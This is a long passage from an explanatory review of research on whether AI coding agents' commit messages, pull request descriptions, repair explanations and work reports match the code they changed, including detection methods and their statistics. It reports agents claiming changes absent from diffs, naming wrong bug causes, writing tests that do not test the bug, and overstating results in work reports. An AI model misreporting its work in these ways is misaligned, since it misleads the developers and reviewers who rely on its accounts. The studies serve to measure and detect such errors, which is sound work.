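If 18% of messages are false, as in the Melbourne sample, about 62% of the messages that gpt-oss-20B flags as false would actually be false. If 1.5% are false, the highest rate Wan and colleagues found for a large model, that share would fall to about 10%.

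The stronger models are good at spotting an added change, which they can look for in the diff. A wrong purpose is harder to spot. In one of the benchmark's examples, a commit to the database Apache Doris deletes a debugging line, and the altered message gives the aim as more accurate monitoring. The developers actually removed the line because it could trigger a bug. gpt-oss-20B classified the message as consistent with the diff under all four prompts that Zhang and colleagues tried. Nothing in the diff contradicted the stated aim, and even the prompt with 20 extra lines of surrounding code didn't help.

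## Pull requests by coding agents that describe absent changes

The models in the Melbourne study described finished diffs, but a coding agent may start describing a pull request before it has changed any code, so the description can include changes the agent never makes. Gong and colleagues looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). Their automatic score flagged 1.7% of the descriptions. Among the mismatches that people then labelled, the most common kind was the "phantom change", where the description includes a change that is missing from the code.

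The pull requests come from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. *AIDev* (2026), the paper that presents the collection, lists whether descriptions match the code as one of the questions for other researchers to study. Gong and colleagues used the part covering projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity. They kept closed pull requests, whether merged or rejected, from projects with permissive licences. Pham and Ghaleb, who used the same part, date its pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, so all the results describe agents that are now more than a year old. The results also cover only the pull request descriptions, not the agents' work reports.

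### A score made of three clues

The score has three components, each between 0 and 1:

- **Scope:** does the length of the description suit the number of lines changed?
- **File type:** if the description mentions tests or documentation, did the agent change files of that type?
- **Task type:** does the wording suit the kind of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature?

The total is a weighted average:

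s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

File type has the largest weight because it is the most concrete evidence. If a description mentions new tests but the diff changes no test files, the two don't match. Gong and colleagues flagged every pull request that scored below 0.61.

Suppose an agent fixes the overflow in `set_name` and writes that it also added tests for long names, but the diff contains no tests. Scope and task type get 0.9 each because the description has a sensible length and sounds like a bug fix. File type gets 0.2 because the tests are missing. The weighted total is 0.27 + 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.62, so the pull request passes despite the low file-type score. If scope and task type had each scored 0.85, the total would be 0.59 and the same false claim would be flagged.

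Other phantom changes don't lower the score. For example, the earlier false account of the `snprintf` patch said that `set_name` checks the input's length and returns an error. The diff edits the relevant file, the sentence is about the right length for a three-line change, and it reads like a bug fix. All three components could be 1, because none of them compares a claim about the program's logic with the code. This is a serious gap for bug fixes, which often change a few lines in a single file.

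Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score may also penalise accurate descriptions for being short and may miss subtle mismatches.

### From flagged pull requests to a true rate

To test the score, two of the authors labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.892. When only clearly misaligned descriptions counted as real cases, the score had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. These figures are consistent with a sample containing 42 such descriptions, of which the score caught 23 and missed 19, with 8 false alarms.

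The precision is therefore calculated from about 31 flagged pull requests, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 57% to 86%. Gong and colleagues also chose the threshold of 0.61 because it worked best on labelled data, which can make the result look better than it is. This is probably a minor problem, because the best threshold barely changed when they repeated the selection on different parts of the data.

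The score flagged 406 of the 23,247 pull requests. At a precision of 0.742, about 301 of those are real mismatches. If those 301 are 54.8% of all real mismatches, there are about 550 in total, or 2.4% of the collection.

That figure is only an illustration, because the 600 were not a simple random sample. Gong and colleagues drew them from groups defined by agent, task type and score range, and low-scoring pull requests are overrepresented. About 5% of the sample fell below the threshold, against 1.7% of the collection. Another estimate from the same labels uses the sample's roughly 569 unflagged pull requests, of which 19, or 3.3%, were misaligned. If that share held for all 22,841 unflagged pull requests, about 760 of them would be misaligned and the true rate would be 4.6%. This is likely to be too high if descriptions just above the threshold were overrepresented in the sample. The 1.7%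 is probably an undercount, but the size of the undercount can't be determined from these labels.

### Which agents and which mismatches

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Merged, if flagged | Merged, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
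| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| **All** | **23,247** | **406 (1.7%)** | **28.3%** | **80.0%** |

Copilot opened 12% of the pull requests but 58% of the flagged ones. The overall rate of 1.7% is low largely because Codex, whose pull requests are rarely flagged, opened almost three-quarters of the total.

The type of task matters less than the agent. The score flagged 113 of 5,319 bug fixes, or 2.1%. The rate was 4.0% for chores, such as changes to build settings, and 3.5% for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour. It was 1.5% for new features and 1.0% for documentation. Test pull requests also had a rate of 1.0% overall, but the rate for Copilot's was 13.7%.

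To find out what was wrong with the descriptions, Gong and colleagues added 374 flagged pull requests to the 600 they had already labelled. Of these 974 pull requests, 432 had descriptions that were misaligned or partially aligned. GPT-5.2 drafted a list of eight mismatch types, and two people refined it and classified the 432 by hand. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that were absent from the code ("phantom changes"). Another 22.0% of the descriptions left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text.

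Among bug fixes whose descriptions didn't match the code, 53.5% had phantom changes, meaning the description included changes that were absent from the code. The type of mismatch varied by agent. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's mismatches, while Cursor's were mostly understatements (52.8%). Codex's were mainly understatements (41.9%) and placeholders (39.8%).

374 of the 974 pull requests were included because the score flagged them, so these shares depend partly on the score. It detects a missing test file but not a missing length check, so false claims about logic are probably more common among real mismatches than in this sample.

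### Why so few were merged

Maintainers merged 17.7% of the flagged bug fixes (20 of 113), compared with 73.6% of the others. Gong and colleagues suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine reviewers' trust, though they note that their data can't establish a cause. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the flagged pull requests were empty or unfinished, so maintainers had nothing to merge.

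As a rough test, we can exclude Copilot's pull requests from the table. Maintainers merged 107 of the remaining 172 flagged pull requests, or 62%, and about 82% of the unflagged ones, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to 20. With Copilot included, maintainers merged 115 flagged pull requests, but they would have merged about 281 at each agent's usual rate. Copilot accounts for about 131 of that shortfall of 166, so the explanation depends mainly on what happened to its 234 flagged pull requests, of which maintainers merged eight.

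Copilot's low usual merge rate is not enough to explain the 17.7% merge rate for flagged bug fixes. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026), a study of bug fixes from the same collection, maintainers merged 845 of Copilot's fixes and closed 713 without merging, a merge rate of 54%. Even if Copilot had written every flagged bug fix, the expected merge rate would be near 54%.

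The order in which Copilot works offers a better explanation. When a user assigns it an issue (a bug report or request), Copilot opens a branch and a pull request at the same time, according to GitHub. It then adds a checklist of planned tasks to the pull request before writing the code. Until October 2025, it used the user's prompt as the initial title, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first version of the description contains the plan and the text of the issue. A Copilot commit from November 2025 in the code of Flutter (2025), Google's toolkit for building apps, has the message "Initial plan" and lists no changed files.

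If a session fails at that point, it leaves a pull request whose title names a fix and whose description details it, but the diff contains no fix. The score makes such a pull request easy to catch, because if the file-type component falls to 0 when the agent changes no files, the total can be at most 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60, just under the threshold. Someone comparing the text with the diff could reasonably label it a phantom change. But the maintainer would close it without feeling deceived, and an unticked item on a plan is arguably not a false claim.

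Gong and colleagues' advice fits this account. They tell people who use agents to verify that the agent actually committed changes, and they tell reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for leftover text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), "[Failed]" and "I'm starting to work on it". This advice suggests that they had met such cases. But they don't report how many of the 406 had an empty diff, which would settle much of the question.

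However, when Sohail and colleagues collected the session records of 7,631 later Copilot pull requests, all from August 2025 onwards, they had to drop only 49 (0.6%) because Copilot had timed out or hit an error before doing any work in at least one session. If the rate was the same in Copilot's first months, sessions that failed at the very start were too rare to explain a flag rate of 8.7%. The 49 would not include abandoned attempts, or sessions that stopped after Copilot had made a plan or explored some of the code. Sohail and colleagues found developers assigning the same issue to Copilot several times, each time with a new pull request. In their final sample, 70% of the unmerged pull requests had no comment asking Copilot for further work.

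Gong and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the agent, the type of task, and the numbers of lines and files changed. Flagged pull requests were still less likely to be merged. This makes it less likely that size in general explains the gap, but empty diffs could still contribute to it, because a maintainer may be glad to accept a one-line fix but has no reason to accept a pull request that changes nothing.

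The number of review comments also slightly supports the simpler reading. Flagged pull requests received an average of 0.37 comments, while the others received 0.64. If reviewers had been objecting to false descriptions, they would probably have commented more on the flagged pull requests. But the difference is very small by the study's own measure of effect size, and reviewers can reject a pull request without commenting.

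Merged pull requests took 55.8 hours to merge on average if they were flagged and 16.0 hours if they weren't, but this gap is hard to interpret. The breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged merges and gives a weighted average of only about 34 hours, so the three missing merges seem to have been very slow and to have raised the overall average considerably. The same breakdown gives an average of about 13 hours for unflagged merges. Copilot's eight flagged merges were quicker than its other merges, averaging 24.0 hours against 70.2. Gong and colleagues describe the gap as around 40 wasted hours per pull request, but the time before merging can include hours when nobody is working on the pull request, such as weekends.

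### What maintainers wrote when they rejected a fix

Comments on rejected pull requests might show whether false text led to the rejection. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, read the discussions of 306 rejected bug fixes by four agents, excluding Codex. They found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. In 23 cases the agent had failed, a category that includes pull requests with no commits. In 17 the fix was incorrect or incomplete. A reviewer in that group wrote "this PR is not doing what it says", the closest these studies come to a complaint about an unfaithful description, though the reviewer may have been complaining about the code.

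Alam and colleagues sorted 326 unmerged fixes into 12 categories by the reason they weren't merged. The most common reasons were that another pull request had already solved the problem (22.1%), that tests failed (18.1%), and that the fix was incorrect or incomplete (15.3%). None of the 12 categories covers false descriptions, and neither do the categories in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, by Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026). They sampled 654 rejected pull requests, a sixth of them by people, and found no stated reason for 67.9%. The share was 80.7% for Copilot's pull requests.

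Rejections without a stated reason are common in other samples too. The reason was unknown for 33.1% of the 353 rejected pull requests in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), and for 38.8% of the rejected security-related ones in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) describes many of its 600 rejected pull requests as closed without any meaningful human interaction. Alam and colleagues put only 4.0% in their category for unexplained closures, but they also examined the code, the commit history and linked issues, so they could assign a cause when no reviewer had stated one.

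If a maintainer closed a pull request because its description was false, the records would therefore often not show that reason, or the case would be counted as an incorrect fix. The lack of a category for false descriptions doesn't show that such rejections never happen, but these records don't support the idea that reviewers reject agents' fixes mainly because of false text.

Unfinished work probably explains most of Copilot's gap in merge rates, and therefore most of the overall gap. It is a weaker explanation for Codex, where 62.5% of flagged pull requests were merged, compared with 87.2% of the rest. Phantom changes were not Codex's main problem. Thin descriptions may have put reviewers off, or an agent that writes a careless description may also tend to write poor code in the same session.

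Cursor's flagged pull requests were merged almost as often as its others, though the comparison is rough because only 31 were flagged. The flagged descriptions mostly left changes out. When a description omits a change, there is still working code to merge, and the reviewer may never notice the omission, as with the kernel patch. Merge decisions are only indirect evidence of whether reviewers spot a false rationale.

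### Descriptions that resemble their diffs

Two other studies of AIDev seem more reassuring. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs than people's were. Pham and Ghaleb found that similarity was slightly lower for agents (0.86) than for people (0.88), but still high.

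Both rely on embeddings, the lists of numbers that Liu and colleagues also used to measure similarity to a diff. For a description *d* and a diff *c*, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity = (d · c) / (‖d‖ ‖c‖)

A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Ogenrwot and Businge obtained averages of 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people with the model CodeBERT, and 0.825 and 0.782 with GraphCodeBERT. They also measured shared vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words, and obtained averages of only 0.125 for agents and 0.101 for people.

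These results are hard to compare with the flag rates because Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests with a recorded diff. That excludes every empty pull request. It would also exclude 291 of the 406 that Gong and colleagues flagged, because maintainers never merged those 291.

The agents' CodeBERT scores are suspiciously uniform. Half lie between 0.914 and 0.961, and the lowest of all 24,014 is 0.72. Either almost every description was good, or the measure scores bad ones nearly as high. One could test this by pairing each description with the diff from another pull request and seeing how far the score drops, but Ogenrwot and Businge report no such check.

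Pham and Ghaleb's figures of 0.86 and 0.88 measure how closely a description resembles the commit messages in the same pull request, without reference to the diff. An agent that claims in its commit message to have added a length check, then repeats the claim in the description, would score well even if the diff contains no such check. The strongest predictor of a high score was the length of the commit messages, which suggests that longer messages give the description more to repeat. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness.

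Gong and colleagues tested directly whether an embedding could find false descriptions. They ran a small embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, on their 600 labelled pull requests. Its recall was 0.786, but its precision was 0.083. These figures correspond to about 398 alarms, of which 33 were right. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The embedding model has an F1 of 0.150, compared with 0.630 for the three-part score. That is barely better than the 0.131 a program would get by flagging all 600 pull requests, with a precision of 7% and a recall of 100%. On the full collection, the embedding model flagged 60.0% of the pull requests, including 83.5% of Copilot's. Flagging only the pull requests on which both methods agreed gave slightly higher precision than the three-part score alone, at 0.760, but recall fell to 0.452.

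A larger embedding model might do better, but similarity mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same subject. "Names that are too long now cause an error in set_name" and "Names that are too long are now cut short in set_name" share most of their words and concern the same function. Both resemble the `snprintf` diff, but only the second is true. A model that has just worked on the code will usually write about the right function even when it gets the behaviour wrong. To tell which sentence is true, a reviewer or a program has to find the line that handles a long name and work out what it returns.

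## Repair explanations that name the wrong cause of the bug

An explanation can describe its diff accurately and still be wrong about the bug behind it. Nguyen Tung and colleagues had people label 1,756 explanations from three automated repair systems, and 69.3% were incorrect. This is the highest overall rate in any of the main studies, but the three systems used models from 2023 and 2024. Error rates were mostly lower in smaller tests of newer models.

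### Judging an explanation against the bug

One of the bugs, Lang-12, is in the Java library Apache Commons Lang. A method that builds random strings doesn't check whether its array of permitted characters is missing or empty. The bug's name comes from Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs with tests and the developers' own fixes. The repair system ThinkRepair responded by changing a different condition:

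```diff
-if (start == 0 && end == 0)
+if (start == 0 || end == 0)
```

The explanation gave this condition as the bug, on the grounds that the method should check whether either number is 0. The actual bug is the missing check on the array. But the explanation fits the diff, so a reviewer who compared the two would find nothing wrong. It would presumably count as aligned under the labels that Gong and colleagues used for pull requests.

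Two people with three to five years' experience in programming and program repair judged each explanation independently, using the developers' patch to see what had been wrong. If either was unsure, or if they disagreed, a third person with more experience helped settle the label. Each judgement took about three minutes on average, for a total of 178 hours.

The first two labellers had a kappa of 0.78, which means they agreed on roughly 91% of the explanations if each called about 69% incorrect. Nguyen Tung and colleagues call this substantial, although it counts as moderate on the scale in their own supplement. Agreement was much higher than in the pilot rounds of the Melbourne commit-message study, probably because both labellers started from the same answer, the developers' patch.

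The developers' patch may also have made the labels stricter. A published example of a correct explanation is right about both the bug and the fix. An explanation with the right cause but a poor fix may therefore have counted as incorrect, so the 69.3% may include some explanations that named the right cause.

| Repair system | Model | Explanations | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | CodeLlama 13B | 431 | 87.5% |
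| MORepair | CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned for repair | 614 | 70.7% |
| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 57.1% |
| **All** | | **1,756** | **69.3%** |

Most of the bugs came from Defects4J. On bugs from other collections, the rates for ThinkRepair and ReInFix were almost the same, while MORepair's fell from 79.4% to 63.4%.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues excluded only incomplete answers and duplicates, so the sample isn't limited to patches that passed their tests. A developer would rarely see an explanation for a patch that had failed its tests. If explanations for failed patches are worse than the rest, which seems likely, the rate among explanations that reach a reviewer would be below 69.3%.

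### Two explanations of JacksonCore-8

The main example in the study shows how close a wrong explanation can be to a right one. JacksonCore-8 is a bug in Jackson, a Java library that reads and writes the data format JSON. The faulty method is part of a class called `TextBuffer`, which holds text while the library processes it:

```java
public char[] getTextBuffer() {
    if (_inputStart >= 0) return _inputBuffer;
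    if (_resultArray != null) return _resultArray;
    if (_resultString != null)
        return _resultArray = _resultString.toCharArray();
    if (!_hasSegments) return _currentSegment;
    return contentsAsArray();
}
```

According to source code comments by FasterXML, the project that develops Jackson, the class can store a long text in several arrays, called segments, to avoid copying. It also has a "shared mode", in which it wraps an array that belongs to another object, such as a parser.

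The method checks each possible location of the text in turn. The first line handles shared mode, and the next three lines return a result the class has already prepared. The line with `!_hasSegments` handles text that fits in a single segment, and the last line joins several segments.

The bug is in the single-segment line. `_currentSegment` can be null, Java's value for a missing object, and the method returns it without checking. A caller that tries to use the array gets a null pointer exception, which stops the program unless other code handles it.

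ReInFix's explanation identified the possible null pointer exception and proposed a null check before the return. Its patch was correct. ThinkRepair's explanation treated returning `_currentSegment` as a mistake in itself. But when the text fits in one segment, that array may well hold the right content, and the method should then return it. ThinkRepair's patch passed every available test but was incorrect.

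Both explanations concern the same line, so checking that they point to the right place would not distinguish them. The reviewer has to know when `_currentSegment` is null and when it holds text, which this method alone doesn't show.

### MetaReJ: questioning a model about altered bugs

Nguyen Tung and colleagues also built MetaReJ, a detector for incorrect explanations. It works like an oral exam, in which an examiner asks follow-up questions to see whether a candidate's answers contradict each other. The idea is that a model that understands a bug should recognise the same bug in rewritten code and notice when the bug is different.

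1. **Rewrite the buggy program.** MetaReJ produces variants with 40 kinds of edit that preserve behaviour and 20 that change it. It then runs the tests. A variant that should keep the bug has to fail the same tests as the original, and a variant with changed behaviour has to fail different ones. MetaReJ discards the rest and selects five dissimilar variants of each type.
2. **Ask for new explanations.** The model sees its original patch again and explains how to fix each variant.
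3. **Ask whether each new explanation applies to the original program.** The same model answers "yes", "no" or "not sure". The right answer is "yes" for variants that keep the bug and "no" for variants that change it.
4. **Count the contradictions.** A wrong answer scores 1, "not sure" scores 0.5, and a right answer scores 0. With N variants of each type, the violation score is

V = (sum of the scores) / 2N

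MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect if V is above 0.5.

Suppose a model answers "no, no, yes, not sure, no" for the five variants that keep the bug. These answers score 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5. For the five that change it, the model answers "yes, no, no, yes, no", which scores 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. The violation score is 5.5 / 10 = 0.55, so MetaReJ flags the explanation.

The published JacksonCore-8 example has one variant of each type. The first rewrites the method as nested `if` and `else` blocks, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. The second replaces `>=` with `>` in the first line, so the method mishandles shared text starting at position 0. ThinkRepair's model got both variants wrong, for a score of 1, while ReInFix's model got both right, for a score of 0.

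The second type of question has a weakness. Changing `>=` to `>` adds a fault but leaves the unchecked return in place. A model that explained both faults could reasonably answer that its explanation applies to the original program, and MetaReJ would count this as a contradiction. This can't happen very often, because correct explanations had an average violation score of only 0.10, compared with 0.73 for incorrect ones.

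The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely a detector's verdicts match the true labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for guessing, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. The last column of the table gives the results when Claude Opus 4.5, rather than the model that wrote the explanation, answered the questions in step 3.

| Repair system | Precision | Recall | Specificity | MCC | MCC with Claude as checker |
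|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| MORepair | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| ReInFix | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The precision is high partly because most of the explanations were wrong. A program that flagged every ThinkRepair explanation would have a precision of 0.875.

Explanations that MetaReJ doesn't flag can also be wrong. Going by the published figures, about 72% of the ThinkRepair explanations it didn't flag were incorrect, as were 50% of MORepair's and 42% of ReInFix's. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that the most common reason was that the model repeated the same wrong reasoning throughout. For Lang-12, when the model was given a rewritten version of the program with the same bug, it again proposed replacing `&&` with `||` and confirmed that this applied to the original. Its answers were consistent, so MetaReJ had no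 contradictions to count.

The simpler detectors did worse. One prompts the model to judge whether its own explanation is untrue. With ThinkRepair's model, this flagged 98% of the incorrect explanations but also every correct one. The best MCC for any existing detector was 0.17. But MetaReJ's advantage depends heavily on choosing dissimilar variants. With randomly chosen ones, its MCC for ThinkRepair fell from 0.34 to 0.04. It also uses many tokens, roughly 30,000 for each explanation.

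Nguyen Tung and colleagues argue that the stronger model was a worse checker because an outside model introduces its own uncertainty, whereas a contradiction between a model's own answers is direct evidence of bad reasoning. I suspect the follow-up explanations also contributed. The older models still wrote these, and they could easily explain a variant badly after explaining the original well. Claude would be right to reject the bad explanation, but MetaReJ would count that rejection against the good one. This would produce more false alarms, and specificity did fall for all three systems, to between 0.60 and 0.80.

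The study reports no test in which Claude just read the original explanation and decided whether it was right, so the result doesn't show that a model is the best judge of its own explanations.

### What newer models get right

No labelled collection of this size seems to exist for explanations by newer models. The nearest equivalent is a small user study in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026). Twelve people rated 24 explanations by gpt-5-mini, three for each of eight bugs. They had a short description of the real cause to compare with each explanation. They accepted the explanation's identification of the problem in 91% of the ratings, and its account of how the fault led to the failure in 78%.

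The bugs were much easier than the ones in the larger study. Porbeck and colleagues chose bugs that lay within a single function and that a test could reproduce in one or two steps. They translated the bugs from Java into Python so that the model couldn't just recall the published fixes. The model received the code, the failing test, the error message and an analysis of which lines mattered.

The 91% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In the main experiment, gpt-5-mini's explanations with the same full set of information averaged only 1.36 out of 6 on the study's quality scale. In the user study, gpt-5-mini as judge gave its own explanations an average of about 3.5 points on just four of the six criteria. Even if its explanations of the four bugs left out of the user study had scored zero, the overall average should have been above 2.

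*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) also found that newer models did well, though at explaining why code is insecure rather than explaining a repair. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a zero for correctness in only 1.2% of its ratings, compared with 6.1% for GPT-5 Mini. Models that made more detection errors also made more explanation errors.

A third test, with less encouraging results, separates the cause of a bug from its symptoms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the rationales models gave for programs they had correctly judged to be buggy. Claude 4.5's rationale matched the true type of bug in only 58% to 75% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but it matched the symptoms in 92% to 98%. The older GPT-4o matched the type of bug about as often, in 58% to 71% of cases. Some mismatches may occur because a reasonable description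 can fall under a different category. Still, the models were clearly better at describing what goes wrong than at identifying the type of fault behind it.

A developer can often see the symptom in the bug report or the failing test. An explanation may sound well informed just because it describes that symptom correctly, even when it gets the cause wrong, and the cause is what the developer needs from it.

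### Patches that change the wrong code

A patch can reveal a wrong diagnosis. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 832 bugs from Defects4J. The models received the faulty functions and some of the project's tests, but had no tools and only one attempt at each task. Besides writing a patch, a model had to either pick out the tests that expose the bug, predict which lines run during those tests, or write new tests that expose it.

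Cai and colleagues checked 812 of the repairs by hand and judged 590 (72.7%) faulty. The largest group of faulty repairs, 271, changed code that was not the cause of the bug. Another 109 changed relevant code but took the wrong approach. GPT-5, one of the newer models, changed the wrong code in 84 of its 268 repairs (31%).

These labels apply to the patches, and nobody labelled the explanations. Presumably, a model that edits the wrong code usually also names the wrong cause, but the study doesn't show how often.

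The set-up also made the diagnosis harder than it would be for a coding agent. In the task of picking out tests, Cai and colleagues sometimes had to split a long list across several prompts, some of which contained no test that exposed the bug. In that task, 43% of the repairs changed the wrong code, compared with 28% in the other two tasks, where the prompts always included the failing tests. An agent that can run the program and look at intermediate values would probably do better still.

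About 16% of the faulty repairs, or roughly 97, passed all the developers' tests. The 222 sound repairs also passed, so about 30% of the test-passing patches in the sample were wrong. The share seems to be smaller with a newer model. *EviACT* (2026) reports an audit of 100 patches by a repair system that uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of these, 78 were correct, 12 passed the tests without properly repairing the bug, and the auditors couldn't decide about the other 10.

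Claude's patch for a bug in the charting library JFreeChart is a typical repair that treats only the symptom. The method `clone()` should copy a series of data points, but when the series was empty, it tried to copy items 0 to −1 and failed. Claude added a special case for empty series, which avoids that failure. The developers instead changed how the method makes its copy, because the old way didn't produce a proper clone. A security patch that merely suppresses a crash is wrong in much the same way.

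A patch can pass its tests even when the model's account of how the program runs is false. Cai and colleagues compared the lines each model predicted would run with the lines that actually ran, and scored the match using F1, where 1 is perfect. For GPT-5's test-passing patches, the average was 0.87 on the buggy program but only 0.71 on the repaired one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.87 and 0.92. Some of GPT-5's errors may be miscounted lines rather than a misunderstanding of the code. But Cai and colleagues found that 39 of the 44 worst predictions from all three models involved branches such as `if` and `else`, where the model has to work out which path the program takes.

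The new tests were also often wrong. A useful test for a bug fails on the buggy program and passes on the developers' repaired version. 48.4% of GPT-5's tests did both, as did 34.6% of DeepSeek-R1's and 30.5% of Claude's.

In one of its failures, Claude wrote a test for Mockito-22, a bug in a method that decides whether two objects are equal. The developers' fix makes the method return true immediately if both references point to the same object. Testing the fix requires comparing an object with itself, but Claude's test only made comparisons involving null, which the buggy method already handled correctly. The test therefore passes with or without the fix. A commit message describing it as a test for the bug would be false, even though the diff contains a new test.

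### Does a wrong explanation mean a wrong patch?

For JacksonCore-8, one explanation and its patch were both right, and the other explanation and patch were both wrong. This fits Nguyen Tung and colleagues' expectation that bad explanations come with bad patches. But they labelled only the explanations, so their study, the largest on the subject, can't show how many of the 539 correct explanations, or of the incorrect ones, came with correct patches.

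Porbeck and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They scored each explanation for clarity, accuracy and usefulness, then gave it to the same model along with information about the bug and asked for a fix. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and explanations based on three types of information, 89% of fixes passed when the explanation scored in the top quarter, 34% when it scored in the bottom quarter, and 50% when there was no explanation. The gaps for gpt-5-mini and Grok-4.1-fast were smaller but in the same direction.

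This suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none, but the comparison has several problems. The model scored its own explanations on most of the criteria. Easy bugs probably led to both better explanations and better fixes. Each fix was checked only against the test that had originally failed.

*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models. It studies the reasoning that four open models wrote while working on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming work. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, came out in August and September 2026. The reasoning is private working rather than an explanation attached to a fix, but such an explanation presumably draws on the same beliefs.

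Another model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the reasoning and compared them with the original code and documentation. People checked a sample of the model's verdicts, and after correction for the errors they found, at least 9.6% of the claims were false. This rate is per claim, so it isn't comparable with the 69.3% for whole explanations.

The models were more reliable about what the task required than about how the existing code worked. The checker rejected 5.5% of claims about requirements and 13.5% of claims about the code. Newer models weren't clearly more accurate. The rejection rate fell from 13.3% to 10.1% between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's predecessor and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but rose from 9.8% to 12.0% between Qwen3.8's predecessor and Qwen3.8. Wang and colleagues attribute most of Qwen's increase to the newer model reasoning more about the existing code, where mistakes are common.

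A false claim in the reasoning is almost useless for predicting whether the patch works. Of the 212 runs that solved their task, 205 contained at least one false claim. In some of these the model identified the mistake later, or the patch didn't depend on it. The share of false claims was only about one or two percentage points higher in failed runs.

Particular false claims do matter, though. Wang and colleagues examined the 188 patches that failed and traced 127 of them to a specific false claim. They then resumed each run just before the end, corrected the claim and let the model revise its patch. In 89% of cases the model fixed the related defect. I would not treat this as proof that the claim caused the defect, because a correction also gives the model a strong hint about what to change. Correcting every such claim solved only 22 of the 188 failed tasks, since many patches had other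 defects too.

One of the failed patches was meant to make the software project Flipt reject invalid settings for the Redis database. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a method that validates the settings and reasoned that Flipt would call it automatically because it existed. But Flipt only validates the top-level sections of its configuration, so it never calls the new method and still accepts invalid settings. In an explanation based on the same belief, the developer would read that Flipt now rejects them, and the diff would seem to confirm it.

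## Work reports that overstate what a fix achieved

Coding agents use work reports to explain bugs, list the checks they ran, and say whether the job is finished. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from real programming sessions with the agents' own records and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In the cases the researchers describe in detail, the agents had usually made a real edit or run a real check, then claimed a result that it didn't establish.

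### One report from each of 435 sessions

The sessions come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of developers' conversations with coding agents. Developers join by installing a tool that logs these conversations. The collection holds almost 18,000 sessions, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The developers are early adopters who work in public and agreed to share their logs, so companies' private projects are missing.

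Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that contained any. After removing reports that were out of scope or hard to classify, they had 435. One author checked each report's claims against the conversation and commands that came before it. Another author verified those labels rather than labelling the reports from scratch, so this sample has no independent measure of agreement.

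The 37% figure has a sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. It also covers all kinds of programming work, and only 12.1% of the prompts in SWE-chat are about debugging, so the rate for bug fixes alone could be higher or lower.

Most of the unfaithful claims were in a small number of reports. Of the 162 affected reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Yang and colleagues also tested a detector on this sample, and its published results imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims with a definite label were unfaithful, or about one in five. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of these (62 + 2 × 43), so the other 57 affected reports, 13% of the sample, must contain at least 336. A user who catches one false claim in a report has good reason to recheck the rest.

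### Claims that users challenged

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues built a separate collection from 1,221 instances of inaccurate reporting that Tang, Chen and colleagues had identified in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. An admission alone proves little, because an agent may give in to an annoyed user even when it was right. Yang and colleagues also compared each claim with the records, which settled 339 claims and left 56 unresolved.

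| Category | Claims | Example |
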